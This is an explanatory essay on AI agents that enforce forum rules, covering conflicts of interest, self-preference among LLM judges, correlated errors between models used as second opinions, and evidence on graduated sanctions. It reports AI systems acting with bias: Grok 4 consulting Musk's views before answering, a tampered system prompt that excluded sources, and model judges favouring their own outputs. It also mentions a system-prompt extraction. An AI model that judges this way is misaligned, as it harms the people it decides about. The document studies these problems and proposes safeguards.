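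Favouritism can also arise without anyone asking for it. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok's displayed reasoning included a search for posts by Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before it answered "Israel". MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) describes a similar test by the data scientist Jeremy Howard, in which 54 of Grok's 64 citations concerned Musk's views.

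Willison got Grok to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question, and found nothing about Musk in it. xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok searched more widely and wrote a long comparison instead. An operator who tested only the second wording would have found nothing wrong.

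People can also interfere directly. Finke and Casper cite Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, as saying that someone had modified Grok's system prompt to exclude sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A system built to follow instructions may follow one like that, so anyone who can instruct or reconfigure an AI enforcer creates a conflict of interest when they become a party to a case.

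On the forum this includes the volunteers, because any of them can pause the agent. A volunteer who lists his bicycle outside the sales board could pause the agent before it reaches his post. This also includes the model's developer, though a company with millions of users is unlikely to intervene in a dispute over a bicycle listing.

### Judging its own words, decisions and history

Two members disagree about whether a post was a sales listing. One types her explanation on her phone, and the other has a chatbot write his. Neither member knows that the chatbot runs on the same model as the agent.

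*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether language models favour their own writing. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries, one by the model itself and the other by another model or a person, without naming the sources. They showed each pair in both orders because the models often changed their choice when the order changed. All three models tended to favour their own summaries, and GPT-4 could identify its own with 73.5 percent accuracy. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, self-preference rose roughly in proportion.

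These results have a serious weakness, because a judge that can't tell good work from bad will often choose its own bad work even if it doesn't favour itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They measured how likely a judge was to choose its own answer when it was the worse of two. Then they replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model, measured again, and counted only the difference as self-preference.

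Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4 percent of the apparent self-preference remained. On news summaries, the original task, the effect disappeared. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries. But some self-preference remained, especially in larger models. On multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answer 65 percent of the time, 23 percentage points more often than it chose another model's wrong answer.

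*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent models and found that every one favoured its own answers. The models answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors, then each ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

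This method compares different judges of the same answer, so a model gets no credit for writing well. It doesn't show which judges were right, because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, but it is hard to see how all eight could be right about themselves. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places, so hiding names is a poor safeguard. A likely explanation is that each model prefers the style it writes in. Roytburg and colleagues would be right not to call that narcissism, but the bias still harms the woman with the phone.

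Clear rules do not always stop a model from favouring its own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code at 20 times the rate for unrelated models, though this ratio compares small numbers, since it judged 97 percent of the code tests correctly. On the instruction-following tasks, most models favoured themselves, but the effect was statistically clear for only two of the twelve. They also found that the bias was much stronger when a judge chose between two answers than when it checked one against a criterion. The forum's agent should therefore check each post against the rule separately, and never choose between two members' accounts.

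The same bias can keep people from getting jobs. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that models screening applicants favour résumés they generated themselves over ones written by people, even when quality is controlled for. An applicant or a forum member could lose out because they wrote without AI help.

When a member asks the agent to review its own decision, the main danger is that it will repeat its mistake. Running it again may correct a random slip, but it won't correct a misunderstanding of the rule. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) supports this indirectly. It reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two versions of a model that differed only in the random numbers used in training, against an average of 0.24 between different models. A correlation of 0 would mean that the judges' errors were unrelated, and 1 that they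 always erred together. The same model with the same instructions is likely to repeat its errors even more.

An agent that handles a complaint about itself, such as that it mutes people who write in dialect, is judging its own conduct. No informed observer would want that, even if the agent were perfectly fair to its critics. The evidence of actual bias is mixed. In one of the two sets of news stories that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, even when the label was false. The newer models that Ansari and colleagues tested showed slightly less bias when names were attached.

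The last connection is a history with one party. Suppose the agent has warned a member six times in a week and he has argued every time. His recorded violations are relevant but the tone of his replies is not, and a model that has the whole exchange in its input may respond to both. A human judge in this position would have to be replaced, but an operator can start a fresh copy of the agent and give it the violations and the new post without the arguments. This takes almost no effort, although it doesn't help if the agent was wrong to record the old violations.

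### How the agent steps aside

Ordinary software should check for conflicts, and it must do so before the agent judges the case. If the agent decided whether it had a conflict, it would again be judging its own case. The operator also can't rely on the agent to disclose a conflict. Finke and Casper found that Claude models disclosed their connection to Anthropic in only a small fraction of responses. The agent may report further conflicts, but it may not dismiss any that the software has found.

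On Pereira's forum, the checks could work like this:

| Conflict | What triggers the check | Who decides instead |
|---|---|---|
| The case concerns the operator | Pereira's name, account or business appears in it | A panel of members |
| The case concerns the model's developer | The company or one of its products appears in it | A volunteer moderator |
| The complaint is about the agent | A member files it as one, or it names the agent | A volunteer moderator |
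| The agent would review its own decision | The agent made the earlier decision | A volunteer who had no part in it |
| The same model may have written one side's text | No reliable trigger exists | The agent checks single posts only; a volunteer decides between conflicting accounts |
| A party can instruct, reconfigure or pause the agent | The party's account has that permission | A panel of members; the party may not use the permission in the case |
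| The agent has a history with one party | More than five exchanges in 30 days | A fresh copy without the exchanges |

A list of names will catch some cases that involve no real conflict, such as a member's phone case advert that mentions the developer without accusing it of anything. Reviewing a few such posts is little work for a volunteer, but if the volunteers get fifty a day, Pereira should narrow the list.

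When a check finds a conflict, the software logs the trigger, the time, anything the agent has already done and the name of whoever takes over. The volunteers should be able to read this log. Pereira, who has the most to hide, should not be able to edit it and remove the record of having been a party.

Human moderators already follow similar procedures. *EA Forum moderator conflict of interest policy* (Cheng, 2025) sets out the rules for a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Moderators tell their colleagues about a conflict, erring on the side of caution. If the conflict is large enough, a different moderator leads the case, though the conflicted moderator may still contribute. Under the policy, moderators should keep a much greater distance when a case involves a romantic partner or an employer, but they should not be paranoid about conflicts, since many people in that community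 know one another.

The policy lets a moderator contribute because she may know things that nobody else does. An AI enforcer has less reason to contribute, since whatever it knows about the case should be in the records. After it steps aside, the forum's agent may put the relevant posts in chronological order and pass them on. Until a person arrives, it may also hide a post that reveals somebody's private details. It should not suggest an outcome, write a summary or discuss the case with either side.

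### A second model as the substitute

The cheapest replacement for a model that steps aside is another company's model. This removes any favouritism towards the first developer, and the second model is less likely to share the first one's preferences in prose style. It doesn't remove a conflict involving the operator, who would also write the second model's instructions.

A second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each model gets 5 percent of cases wrong. In 10,000 cases, the first makes 500 errors. If the two models' errors are independent, the second repeats 25 of them. If it instead repeats 60 percent of them, the second opinion fails to help 300 people, twelve times as many. Testing the models separately would not reveal this problem, because each still has an error rate of 5 percent.

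When one AI judge is wrong, a 60 percent chance that another is also wrong is realistic. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs with trusted labels. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For judges that err in 8 percent of cases, that correlation implies a chance of about 60 percent.

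The same correlation means that a panel of models adds little. A standard approximation treats *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r* as equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. For these three, that is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. Hossain and colleagues also tested ten judges built from smaller models and found a correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

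*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models on a leaderboard of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33 percent. The figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often a second model errs when the first does. But it does show that models from different companies make some of the same specific mistakes, and the paper found more agreement on errors among more accurate models. Forecasting errors are also correlated. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the correlations between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions were 0.74 to 0.82.

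Some of this agreement may arise because some questions are harder than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that succeed on easy items and fail on hard ones will agree more than chance predicts, even if nothing else links them. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by how smaller models did, and the correlation among leading models barely changed on their main dataset. On another, it fell from 0.42 to 0.38. Whatever the cause, if both models fail on difficult cases, a member who wants a second opinion will find the second model least useful on the cases where he most needs one.

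A more unusual judge doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with systems built specifically to make decisions, and finds that the language models repeated nearly all of one such system's confident errors. Possible causes include overly literal reading and unwritten conventions, which are common on forums.

Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent, but this is useful only if the weak models don't make too many errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose only from 90 to 91.5 percent, and a panel of just the three leading models from different companies did better, at 93.3 percent.

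Before relying on a second model, Pereira should give it 100 cases that she knows the agent got wrong and count how many of the errors it repeats. If it repeats 60, it can still flag cases for a person, but it shouldn't be the only check on them.

### A person or a panel of members

A volunteer moderator can know the forum's jokes and old quarrels and ask Pereira an awkward question. But a person with no stake in a case can still be biased.

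Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Power Echoes* with disputes from Dianping, a Chinese review site where merchants often contest customers' complaints. They started with 100 real disputes and made versions that added or changed one feature, such as a threat or an offer of compensation, while keeping the core facts. Fifty participants each judged 70 disputes on a five-point scale from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the customer. Half of the participants also saw suggestions presented as coming from an AI, which the researchers had written using verdicts and reasons from Dianping's own users.

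Among participants without suggestions, five of the ten features increased support for merchants. The share choosing "support the merchant" rose by 15.5 percentage points when one side offered or asked for compensation, and by 11.2 points when one side made a threat. It rose regardless of which side made the offer, request or threat. One participant thought a merchant's threat sounded normal or official, whereas a customer's was more of an emotional outburst.

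The supposed AI suggestions weakened four of the five biases, including those involving threats and compensation. They strengthened the fifth, a tendency to side with the merchant when somebody cited a rule. They also produced a new bias when a statement included a web link, even though the link led nowhere. One participant trusted such links more because they assumed the AI had verified them.

Some of the weaker effects may be due to chance, since the study tested ten features on 50 people, but those for threats and compensation in the group without suggestions are much stronger. The experiment shows that sensible advice labelled as AI can help in some ways and mislead in others. It can't show that a real model would reduce bias, because the advice came from people. Three of the paper's ten authors work for Meituan, which owns Dianping, though the company would not obviously want a finding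 that reviewers favour merchants.

The framing of the advice also mattered. Suggestions that gave reasons against one side moved participants towards the customer, while those that gave reasons for a side had no significant effect. The forum's agent should therefore hand over the posts without a summary, because its choice of what to mention could influence the result even after it steps aside.

The volunteers have their own conflict of interest in cases about Pereira, because she appointed them and can dismiss them. They may also see her word as more official than a member's, as the participants did with merchants. A panel of members is better for these cases. Dianping already asks its users to vote on disputes and publishes their verdicts and reasons. The forum could draw seven people at random from its 2,000 active members, leaving out anyone who has quarrelled with either side, and give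 the panel two days to discuss the case before voting. In the experiments on perceived legitimacy, people accepted juries more readily when jurors discussed cases first.

Panels are slow, and they take up the time of people who came to talk about something else. They can also be quicker than a single moderator to punish an unpopular member, because the panel members themselves dislike him. For these reasons, it would be a mistake to send every conflict to a panel. But a panel works well in the spreadsheet case, because it can hide two of the three links as repeats and leave the third, which applies the rule while keeping the accusation up.

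### When stepping aside doesn't solve the problem

Sometimes everyone who could decide a case has a conflict of interest. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the US Supreme Court had to rule on whether Congress could cancel pay rises for federal judges, including the justices. It heard the case under the rule of necessity, which allows a judge with an interest in a case to decide it if disqualifying every such judge would leave nobody to do so.

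Necessity is easy to abuse because an operator can always say that nobody else was available. On a forum, it should justify only urgent actions that can be undone. If someone posts Pereira's home address overnight, her agent should hide the post, even though she is the victim and controls the agent. It should not mute the person who posted it unless the address keeps reappearing. The log should record that the agent acted despite a conflict of interest, and a panel should decide on any penalty once its members are available.

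A member may also try to create a conflict of interest. A man who sells watches could start every advertisement with a complaint that the agent is corrupt, hoping that the agent will step aside and leave each one to an overworked volunteer. If that worked, he could choose his judge by attacking the one he didn't want. Courts generally don't let litigants disqualify a judge merely by insulting or suing the judge. Wikipedia similarly doesn't treat administrators as involved if their only dealings with an editor were administrative.

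The forum can divide the post in two. A volunteer looks at the complaint about corruption, and the agent hides the advertisement. Insults aimed at the agent likewise give it no reason to step aside from an unrelated case. The agent therefore continues to judge someone who is accusing it, which looks bad if the accusation turns out to be true. If the volunteer finds any substance in the complaint, she should review everything the agent has done to him since he made it. He could also reach the limit of five exchanges on purpose, but he has little reason to, because he would only get a fresh copy of the agent with his violations still on record.

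Conflicts of interest are hardest to handle when they affect every case. Suppose Pereira sells banner space on the forum. Unpaid advertisements compete with it, so each one the agent hides protects her income a little. She can't pass every advertising case to a panel without taking away the agent's main job. The same problem is much larger on a marketplace that earns commission from merchants and also decides their disputes with customers.

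A general interest is different from a stake in who wins. A judge who pays tax can hear tax cases, because nearly everyone pays tax and one ruling seldom affects the judge's own bill. Pereira likewise wants a forum free of spam, but so do her members, who approved the rule against advertising. Her interest differs from theirs when a poster is one of her customers or a customer's rival. Those cases can go to a panel, and a list of the companies that buy banners is enough to identify them.

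Stepping aside can't fix a bias too small to see in any one case, such as a slightly lower threshold for hiding small traders' posts. Someone whom Pereira doesn't pay should compare how often the agent hides similar posts by banner buyers and by everyone else, and publish the result. If a gap in those rates persists after Pereira has corrected the instructions, the members should take the advertising rule out of the agent's mandate. A marketplace that depends on commission from its merchants would have to go further and let an independent body decide the disputes, since its customers can't vote on its agent's mandate.

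## Whether graduated sanctions work

A man who has posted on Pereira's forum for three years puts a link to his daughter's bakery in four threads. He has no connection with Pereira and no history with the agent, so the agent has no reason to step aside and must choose a penalty. Its mandate lets it hide the posts and mute him for up to 24 hours. It could mute him for the full 24 hours, hoping to stop him from ever doing it again, or it could hide the posts with a warning and mute him only if he does it again.

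Graduated sanctions are penalties that start mild and get harsher as violations become more serious or are repeated. Many platforms use them, but the best-known argument for them comes from research on pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals.

### Ostrom's principle

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied resources that many people share and anyone can overuse. Until the 1980s, many scholars presumed that the users of such a resource couldn't organise themselves to manage it, and recommended government control or private ownership. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom described groups that had managed shared resources themselves for generations, and proposed eight design principles that they seemed to share. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) reproduces her wording of the fifth, under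 which people who break the rules are likely to receive graduated sanctions, depending on the seriousness and context of the offence, from other users, from officials who answer to the users, or from both. The principle is partly about who imposes the sanctions, which is easy to forget when applying it to software.

One reason to start with mild sanctions is that people make mistakes. A farmer who opens his sluice on the wrong day may have misread the rota, and a heavy fine could anger a neighbour who had been cooperating. According to *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021), Ostrom stressed that it matters more that graduated sanctions are "initially forgiving" than that they are sanctions. Game theorists had supposed that a group could govern itself only if its members feared that cheating by one would set off cheating by all the others and ruin everyone.

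Even a token fine also shows the farmer that somebody saw him and that he can expect to be seen next time, and it reassures his neighbours. In Ostrom's account, people tend to follow a rule as long as others do, so a farmer who waits his turn for water needs to know that cheats get caught, but he doesn't need to see them ruined. The group reserves heavier penalties for anyone who keeps breaking the rule.

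The traditional theory of deterrence argues against graduated sanctions, since it holds that people break rules less when the penalty is harsher. A mild first penalty lets every member break a rule once with little consequence, and the later penalties don't deter someone who only wants to break it once. On a forum with 40,000 members, those single violations could add up.

### What studies of shared resources found

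Cox and his co-authors collected 91 studies evaluating Ostrom's principles since her book appeared. They took 77 cases from the detailed studies, each about one or more communities managing a resource. For each case, they recorded whether the community had managed the resource successfully over the long term and whether each principle applied. Many of the original researchers hadn't mentioned every principle, so the results for graduated sanctions rest on 36 cases and those for accountable monitors on 38. A monitor here is anyone who checks on the users and the resource, such as a forest guard.

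| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated sanctions | 13 | 7 |
| No graduated sanctions | 4 | 12 |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 | 1 |
| Monitors who don't | 2 | 8 |

Communities succeeded 65 percent of the time with graduated sanctions and 25 percent of the time without them. Twenty-five cases fit Ostrom's principle and 11 contradict it, a ratio of 2.3. The effect size is 0.398, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. For accountable monitors, the ratio is 11.7 and the effect size 0.792, the highest for any of the principles. The comparison is rough because the two results come from overlapping but different sets of cases, but success seems much more closely associated with accountable monitors than with graduated sanctions.

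A correlation like this can't show that graduated sanctions caused the success. A community whose members already trust one another may find it easy to forgive a first offence, while one whose forest is disappearing may start fining everybody heavily. In that case the success would explain the mild penalties. Cox and colleagues describe a real example of this reversal, from Agrawal and Chhatre's study of 95 community forests in India. Forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards and imposed fines when their forests were already in trouble.

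The review found that studies that set out to evaluate Ostrom's principles were no more favourable than studies that never mentioned them. This is some evidence against the worry that researchers who admired her found what they were looking for.

The individual cases also show that a written penalty scale can have little effect. Three communities in Maharashtra, in western India, all had graduated sanctions on paper, but only the one that strictly applied them managed its forest well. In the Nkayi District of Zimbabwe, by contrast, the researcher Frances Cleaver found that people would rather spend their time negotiating a consensus about water than imposing penalties. The village that seemed to cooperate best over water also held frequent and cheerful parties. Formal sanctions may add little where people have so many other ties to each other.

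### Commons that lasted without them

De Moor and her co-authors tested Ostrom's principle against a much longer record. They examined the written rules of 24 historical commons (ten in the Netherlands, seven in Spain and seven in England), some of which had kept records for more than six hundred years. They noted whether each rule carried a penalty and, if so, what kind.

Graduated penalties were rare. They made up 7 percent of the total in the Netherlands, 1 percent in Spain and none in England. More than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried no penalty.

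One exception was Exel, in the east of the Netherlands, where commoners complained in 1621 that some people were keeping too many sheep. They agreed to count everyone's flock on Saint Lambert's Day. An owner with more sheep than he was entitled to would pay 6 stuivers for each extra animal the first time, twice that the second time, and an amount still to be decided the third time.

A tougher Coevorden rule, recorded in 1617, required owners to have their animals branded before driving them onto the common. An owner who failed to do so was fined 1 daalder and given eight days to comply. If he missed that deadline, he was fined another daalder. If he still refused, he lost the animals, half to the lords and half to the town. Because the two fines were equal, an owner paid more only by continuing to refuse, and he could end the matter at any point by having the smith brand his animals.

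Commoners also fitted penalties to the case in other ways. In Spain, 27 percent of sanctions varied with the circumstances or the offender. Under such rules, the same trespass could carry a different fine by day than by night. Most online systems rely on the number of earlier offences, which was only one of the factors commoners considered.

De Moor and colleagues conclude that graduated sanctions don't deserve the important role that Ostrom gave them, but their evidence shows only that a common could survive for centuries without written graduated penalties. They selected commons that had lasted, so they had no failures for comparison and can't show whether such penalties would have helped. Informal penalties also don't appear in archives. If neighbours usually warned someone who grazed too many sheep before anyone reported it, a flat fine in the rule book was the second step in a graduated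 system.

Their comparison between countries may be more useful to the operator of a website. In England, 79 percent of rules carried a penalty, against 42 percent in the Netherlands and 45 percent in Spain, and by the end of the English records almost every rule had one. Dutch commoners mostly made their rules themselves at annual meetings. In England the manor court had that power, although commoners could sit on its jury. De Moor and colleagues suggest that people who help to make a rule understand the reasons for it and need less punishment. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the comparison covers only three countries, which differed in many other ways.

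### A test in the laboratory

Unlike village histories, an experiment can separate cause from effect. In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, van Klingeren and Buskens (2023) had participants play a game in which they shared a resource and could punish one another for overusing it. They compared graduated sanctioning, in which the severity of a punishment depended on how often the player had misbehaved before, with a strict system in which it did not. They also varied whether they imposed the system or let the players choose it.

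Graduated sanctions sustained cooperation better than strict sanctions in the long term. The results only partly supported the idea that sanctions work better when players choose them, which is a little surprising given how much weight Ostrom and De Moor both put on self-government. Choosing a penalty system for an hour's game may have little in common with living under one's own rules for thirty years.

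This laboratory game is the most direct evidence that graduation itself helps, rather than just being common in successful groups. But the players punished one another, with no outside enforcer, and the game leaves out much of what makes enforcement difficult online, such as offenders who leave or return under a new name.

### Warnings and removals online

Most research on online enforcement examines a single step, such as a warning, a removal or a ban. It shows what some of these steps do, but it can't show whether a whole sequence of penalties works.

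The mildest step is a warning. In the summer of 2020, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, in *Short of Suspension*, looked for Twitter users who might believe they were about to lose their accounts. They found 4,327 people who regularly used hateful language and followed one of 27 users whom Twitter had just suspended. They randomly assigned each of these followers one of six public warnings or no warning. The warnings told recipients that someone they followed had lost an account, probably for hateful language, and that the same could happen to them.

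A warning reduced the share of a user's tweets containing hateful terms by 0.7 percentage points over the next week, a tenth of the average of about 7 percent. A politer warning that acknowledged the user's right to free expression reduced the share by 15 to 20 percent, according to *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2021). The differences between messages were too small to be sure of, so they don't justify redesigning a notice. The effect of the warnings had disappeared a month later.

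The result is modest, but the warnings came from strangers with about 100 followers and no power to suspend anyone. Yildirim and colleagues expect that an official warning from Twitter would have had a larger effect. That seems likely for a first warning, but users would presumably learn to ignore warnings from a platform that issues them constantly and rarely follows through.

The best evidence about automated penalties comes from Facebook. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) examines 412 million comments by American adults. A classifier scores comments for violence and incitement. If a comment's score is above one threshold, the system hides it from anyone using the default settings. If the score is above a higher threshold, the system deletes the comment and warns the commenter. If the commenter has broken the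 rules once recently, Facebook also suspends them from posting for 24 hours, under the strike system described in the next section.

The researchers compared comments that scored just above a threshold with comments just below it. Because such a tiny difference in score is almost unrelated to what the author is like, the comparison comes close to a randomised experiment. The threshold doesn't alone determine whether a comment is deleted, because people also report comments and other systems sometimes intervene, so the researchers adjusted for how much crossing it raised the chance of deletion.

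For people without a recent violation, deletion with a warning led to 0.12 fewer hidden or deleted comments over the following week, a reduction of about half from the average of 0.23 among similar users just below the threshold. Part of this reduction came from people writing less, as they posted 4.6 fewer comments against an average of 13. By the fourth week, the effect on how much they wrote was no longer clear, but the reduction in violations had lasted.

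This result matters for AI enforcement because a machine made the decision and nobody involved knew the offender. A mild penalty can apparently change behaviour even when the enforcer and the offender have no relationship. But the study counted only violations that Facebook caught, so someone who learned to phrase a threat more carefully would look reformed. Cheng also worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, which has an interest in showing that its moderation works.

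Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that hiding a comment had no detectable effect on the commenter's behaviour. Commenters may not have noticed the penalty, and so learned nothing from it, since the researchers mention a warning only for deletions. But the hidden comments were also milder than the deleted ones, so the study can't show that deletion would work better than hiding for the same comment. Still, an operator who quietly hides posts to spare people's feelings has little reason to expect their behaviour to improve.

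In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also led to about 0.9 fewer later violations by other people. They behaved better because they never saw the deleted comment and had nothing to reply to. Ostrom's reassurance can't explain the effect, because Facebook showed other users no sign that it had deleted anything.

### How long to shut someone out

Wikipedia publishes every temporary block by its administrators, with the reason and length. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) used this record to follow 6,026 editors after their first block. The study included only editors who had been active for at least a month and whose offence was something a committed editor might do, such as a personal attack or a fight over an article's wording. Half of the first blocks in the record lasted a day or less.

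Within six months, 30 percent of these editors had left, a third of them during the block. The paper gives inconsistent figures for repeat offences over the same period, 38.5 percent in the main analysis and 18 percent in the introduction.

Editors whose block lasted more than a day were about as likely to be blocked again as those with a shorter block. But they were more likely to leave, with 30 percent gone within a month against 24 percent. If both findings are real, an administrator who lengthens a first block loses about six more editors in every hundred without making repeat blocks less likely.

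These patterns may not be entirely due to block length, because administrators choose how long each block lasts. If they give longer blocks to people who would otherwise reoffend more, then equal rates of reoffending after short and long blocks could mean that the longer blocks worked. The same choice could explain the departures, since people given longer blocks may have been in bitter disputes and already close to leaving.

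Administrators later shortened the blocks of 15 percent of the editors. These editors were significantly less likely to offend again, although the typical reduction was only 22 hours. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil think shortening a block persuades people that the system is fair. In support of this, editors who apologised while blocked reoffended less, and those who challenged the administrators reoffended somewhat more.

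A simpler explanation, which is hard to rule out, is that administrators shorten blocks for editors who were going to behave anyway. They mostly shorten a block when an editor admits the fault and convinces them that it won't happen again, so if they are any good at judging sincerity, they will pick out those editors. There is no reason to expect the same results from an AI enforcer that shortened every mute by 22 hours, or shortened it for anyone who typed "sorry".

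Blocks had the least effect on the editors most attached to Wikipedia. Those who commented most were less likely to leave during a block but more likely to offend again. Newcomers were more likely both to leave and to offend again. A first penalty is therefore riskiest for new members, who are also the most likely to have broken a rule by accident.

### After a ban

In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 of its communities for promoting hatred. Members kept their accounts, so Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Ban*, could follow them elsewhere on the site. They used a classifier to score the toxicity of comments by 16,828 people who had regularly participated in 15 of the largest closed communities, covering the seven months before and after the closures.

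Of these people, 15.6 percent stopped posting on Reddit, and they had been somewhat more toxic than the others. Those who stayed became 6.6 percent less toxic on average. But about 5 percent became much more toxic. Their scores rose by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Cima and colleagues describe as an increase of more than 70 percent because the median score before the ban was 0.137. They also found that among people whose behaviour changed drastically, far more got worse than got better, and they describe those who got worse as resentful.

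Resentment is a reasonable guess, and criminologists have theories of why punishment can provoke resistance. But the study had no comparison group, and some people's language would have worsened over any 14 months, especially in 2020. The imbalance among drastic changes is also partly arithmetic. The researchers highlighted changes of more than 0.25, and most people started well below that, so their scores could rise by 0.25 but couldn't fall by that much without going below zero. The finding that a minority grew more toxic is worth taking seriously, but the ban may have caused less of the increase than the paper suggests.

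Heavy sanctions can also have effects that lighter ones don't. In *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025) tracked activity in r/exredpill, a Reddit community that helps men leave antifeminist movements, as Reddit penalised some of those movements' largest communities. Reddit first quarantined two of them, r/Braincels and r/MGTOW, removing them from search and recommendations and showing visitors a warning. It banned each a year or more later.

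The researchers used 48 other communities with a similar mix of young, mostly right-leaning men to estimate what would have happened without the quarantines and bans. They found little evidence that quarantines sent anyone to r/exredpill. Its activity rose by 88 percent after one ban and 65 percent after the other, and the number of first-time posters also rose. They found no spike in toxicity, so the newcomers apparently hadn't come to pick fights.

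People who post in a recovery forum haven't necessarily changed their minds, and the study doesn't cover people who went to other websites instead. But its findings challenge the view that the mildest effective penalty is always best, because a year of quarantine did not have the effect on r/Braincels that the ban did. Russo and colleagues suggest that a ban can be a turning point for people who already have doubts, because it breaks up the routine and company that kept them there. If so, interrupting that routine and company matters more than how unpleasant the penalty is, and a small penalty can't interrupt them.

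### What carries over to an AI enforcer

In Exel, the offender's neighbours counted the sheep. They probably knew whether he was greedy or had simply failed to sell his lambs, and he might one day do the counting himself. The forum's agent sees only an account and its posts. Some of the reasons for graduated sanctions apply better than others when an agent like this, rather than a neighbour, enforces the rules.

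Graduated sanctions show people that someone has noticed them, and this function carries over best when an AI agent does the enforcing. In the Facebook study, an automatic deletion and a warning changed people's behaviour for weeks. An agent is also likely to apply a penalty scale as written, which only one of the three communities in Maharashtra did.

Forgiveness works for people who made a mistake and want to stay. The Wikipedia study deliberately excluded spammers and vandals because they have no reason to reform, but advertisers are a large part of the agent's work. A company with fifty throwaway accounts will treat a warning as permission to post once from each. A Dutch commoner's rights usually came with a particular farm, so he couldn't leave his record behind without giving up the farm. The bakery owner's father similarly has three years of posts and acquaintances to lose. The research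 gives no reason to start gently with an account created this morning, whose owner has no such history to lose.

Penalties can reassure the members who follow the rules only if those members know about them. In a village, everyone would soon hear that a neighbour had paid a fine, but on the forum a hidden post just disappears, and members who never see a penalty may conclude that nobody enforces the rule. Pereira could publish a monthly count of hidden posts and mutes for each rule. Members would then know that the rules are enforced, and nobody would be shamed, though none of these studies tested whether a published count reassures people as much as gossip does.

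The agent can fit a penalty to a case in the crudest way, by counting earlier violations, but it often lacks the context that Ostrom's wording requires. This is another reason why the mandate should leave larger penalties to moderators.

Accountability is harder to reproduce, and it is the part of Ostrom's design with the most evidence behind it in the review by Cox and colleagues. They describe two forests in Nepal that both employed guards. In one, the households paid and supervised the guards themselves. In the other, the local authorities paid them, the villagers had no part in either task, and by the end of the study people were taking too much wood. Pereira's members are closer to the first group of villagers, because they voted for the agent's mandate and can end it. Users of a large platform can do neither, so the platform may copy Ostrom's penalties and still lack this accountability.

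Some commons also punished the enforcers. Under a 1704 rule at Raalterwoold, in the Netherlands, anyone who grazed sheep on a protected marsh was fined 2 goudgulden, and a sworn officer who failed to report it was fined four times as much. On the forum, Pereira has to bear any such consequence.

For the man with the bakery, all this favours hiding the links and sending him a polite warning. He has shown no sign of defiance, and muting him for a day would risk driving him away for a benefit nobody has been able to measure.

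It is less certain what the agent should do if he posts the links again, because the evidence for a mild first penalty is stronger than the evidence for increasing it. None of the online studies compared a rising scale with a flat one. On Facebook, deletion with a 24-hour suspension reduced later violations among repeat offenders by about 0.28 over four weeks, compared with 0.19 for first offenders who only received a warning. But the margins of error overlap, and people on a second violation differ from people on their first, so it is unclear whether the suspension added anything.

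A platform could test graduated sanctions by removing the post in every case and choosing at random whether a second violation brings another warning or a day's suspension. Researchers usually hesitate to randomise moderation because it would leave harmful posts up, but in this design every such post is removed. Suppose 38.5 percent of people who receive a second warning offend again, the higher of the two Wikipedia figures, and suspension would cut this to 30 percent. A trial would then need about 485 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Pereira, with 2,000 active members, might wait years for enough second offenders, while a large platform could enrol them in a day.

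## Setting the steps from warning to ban

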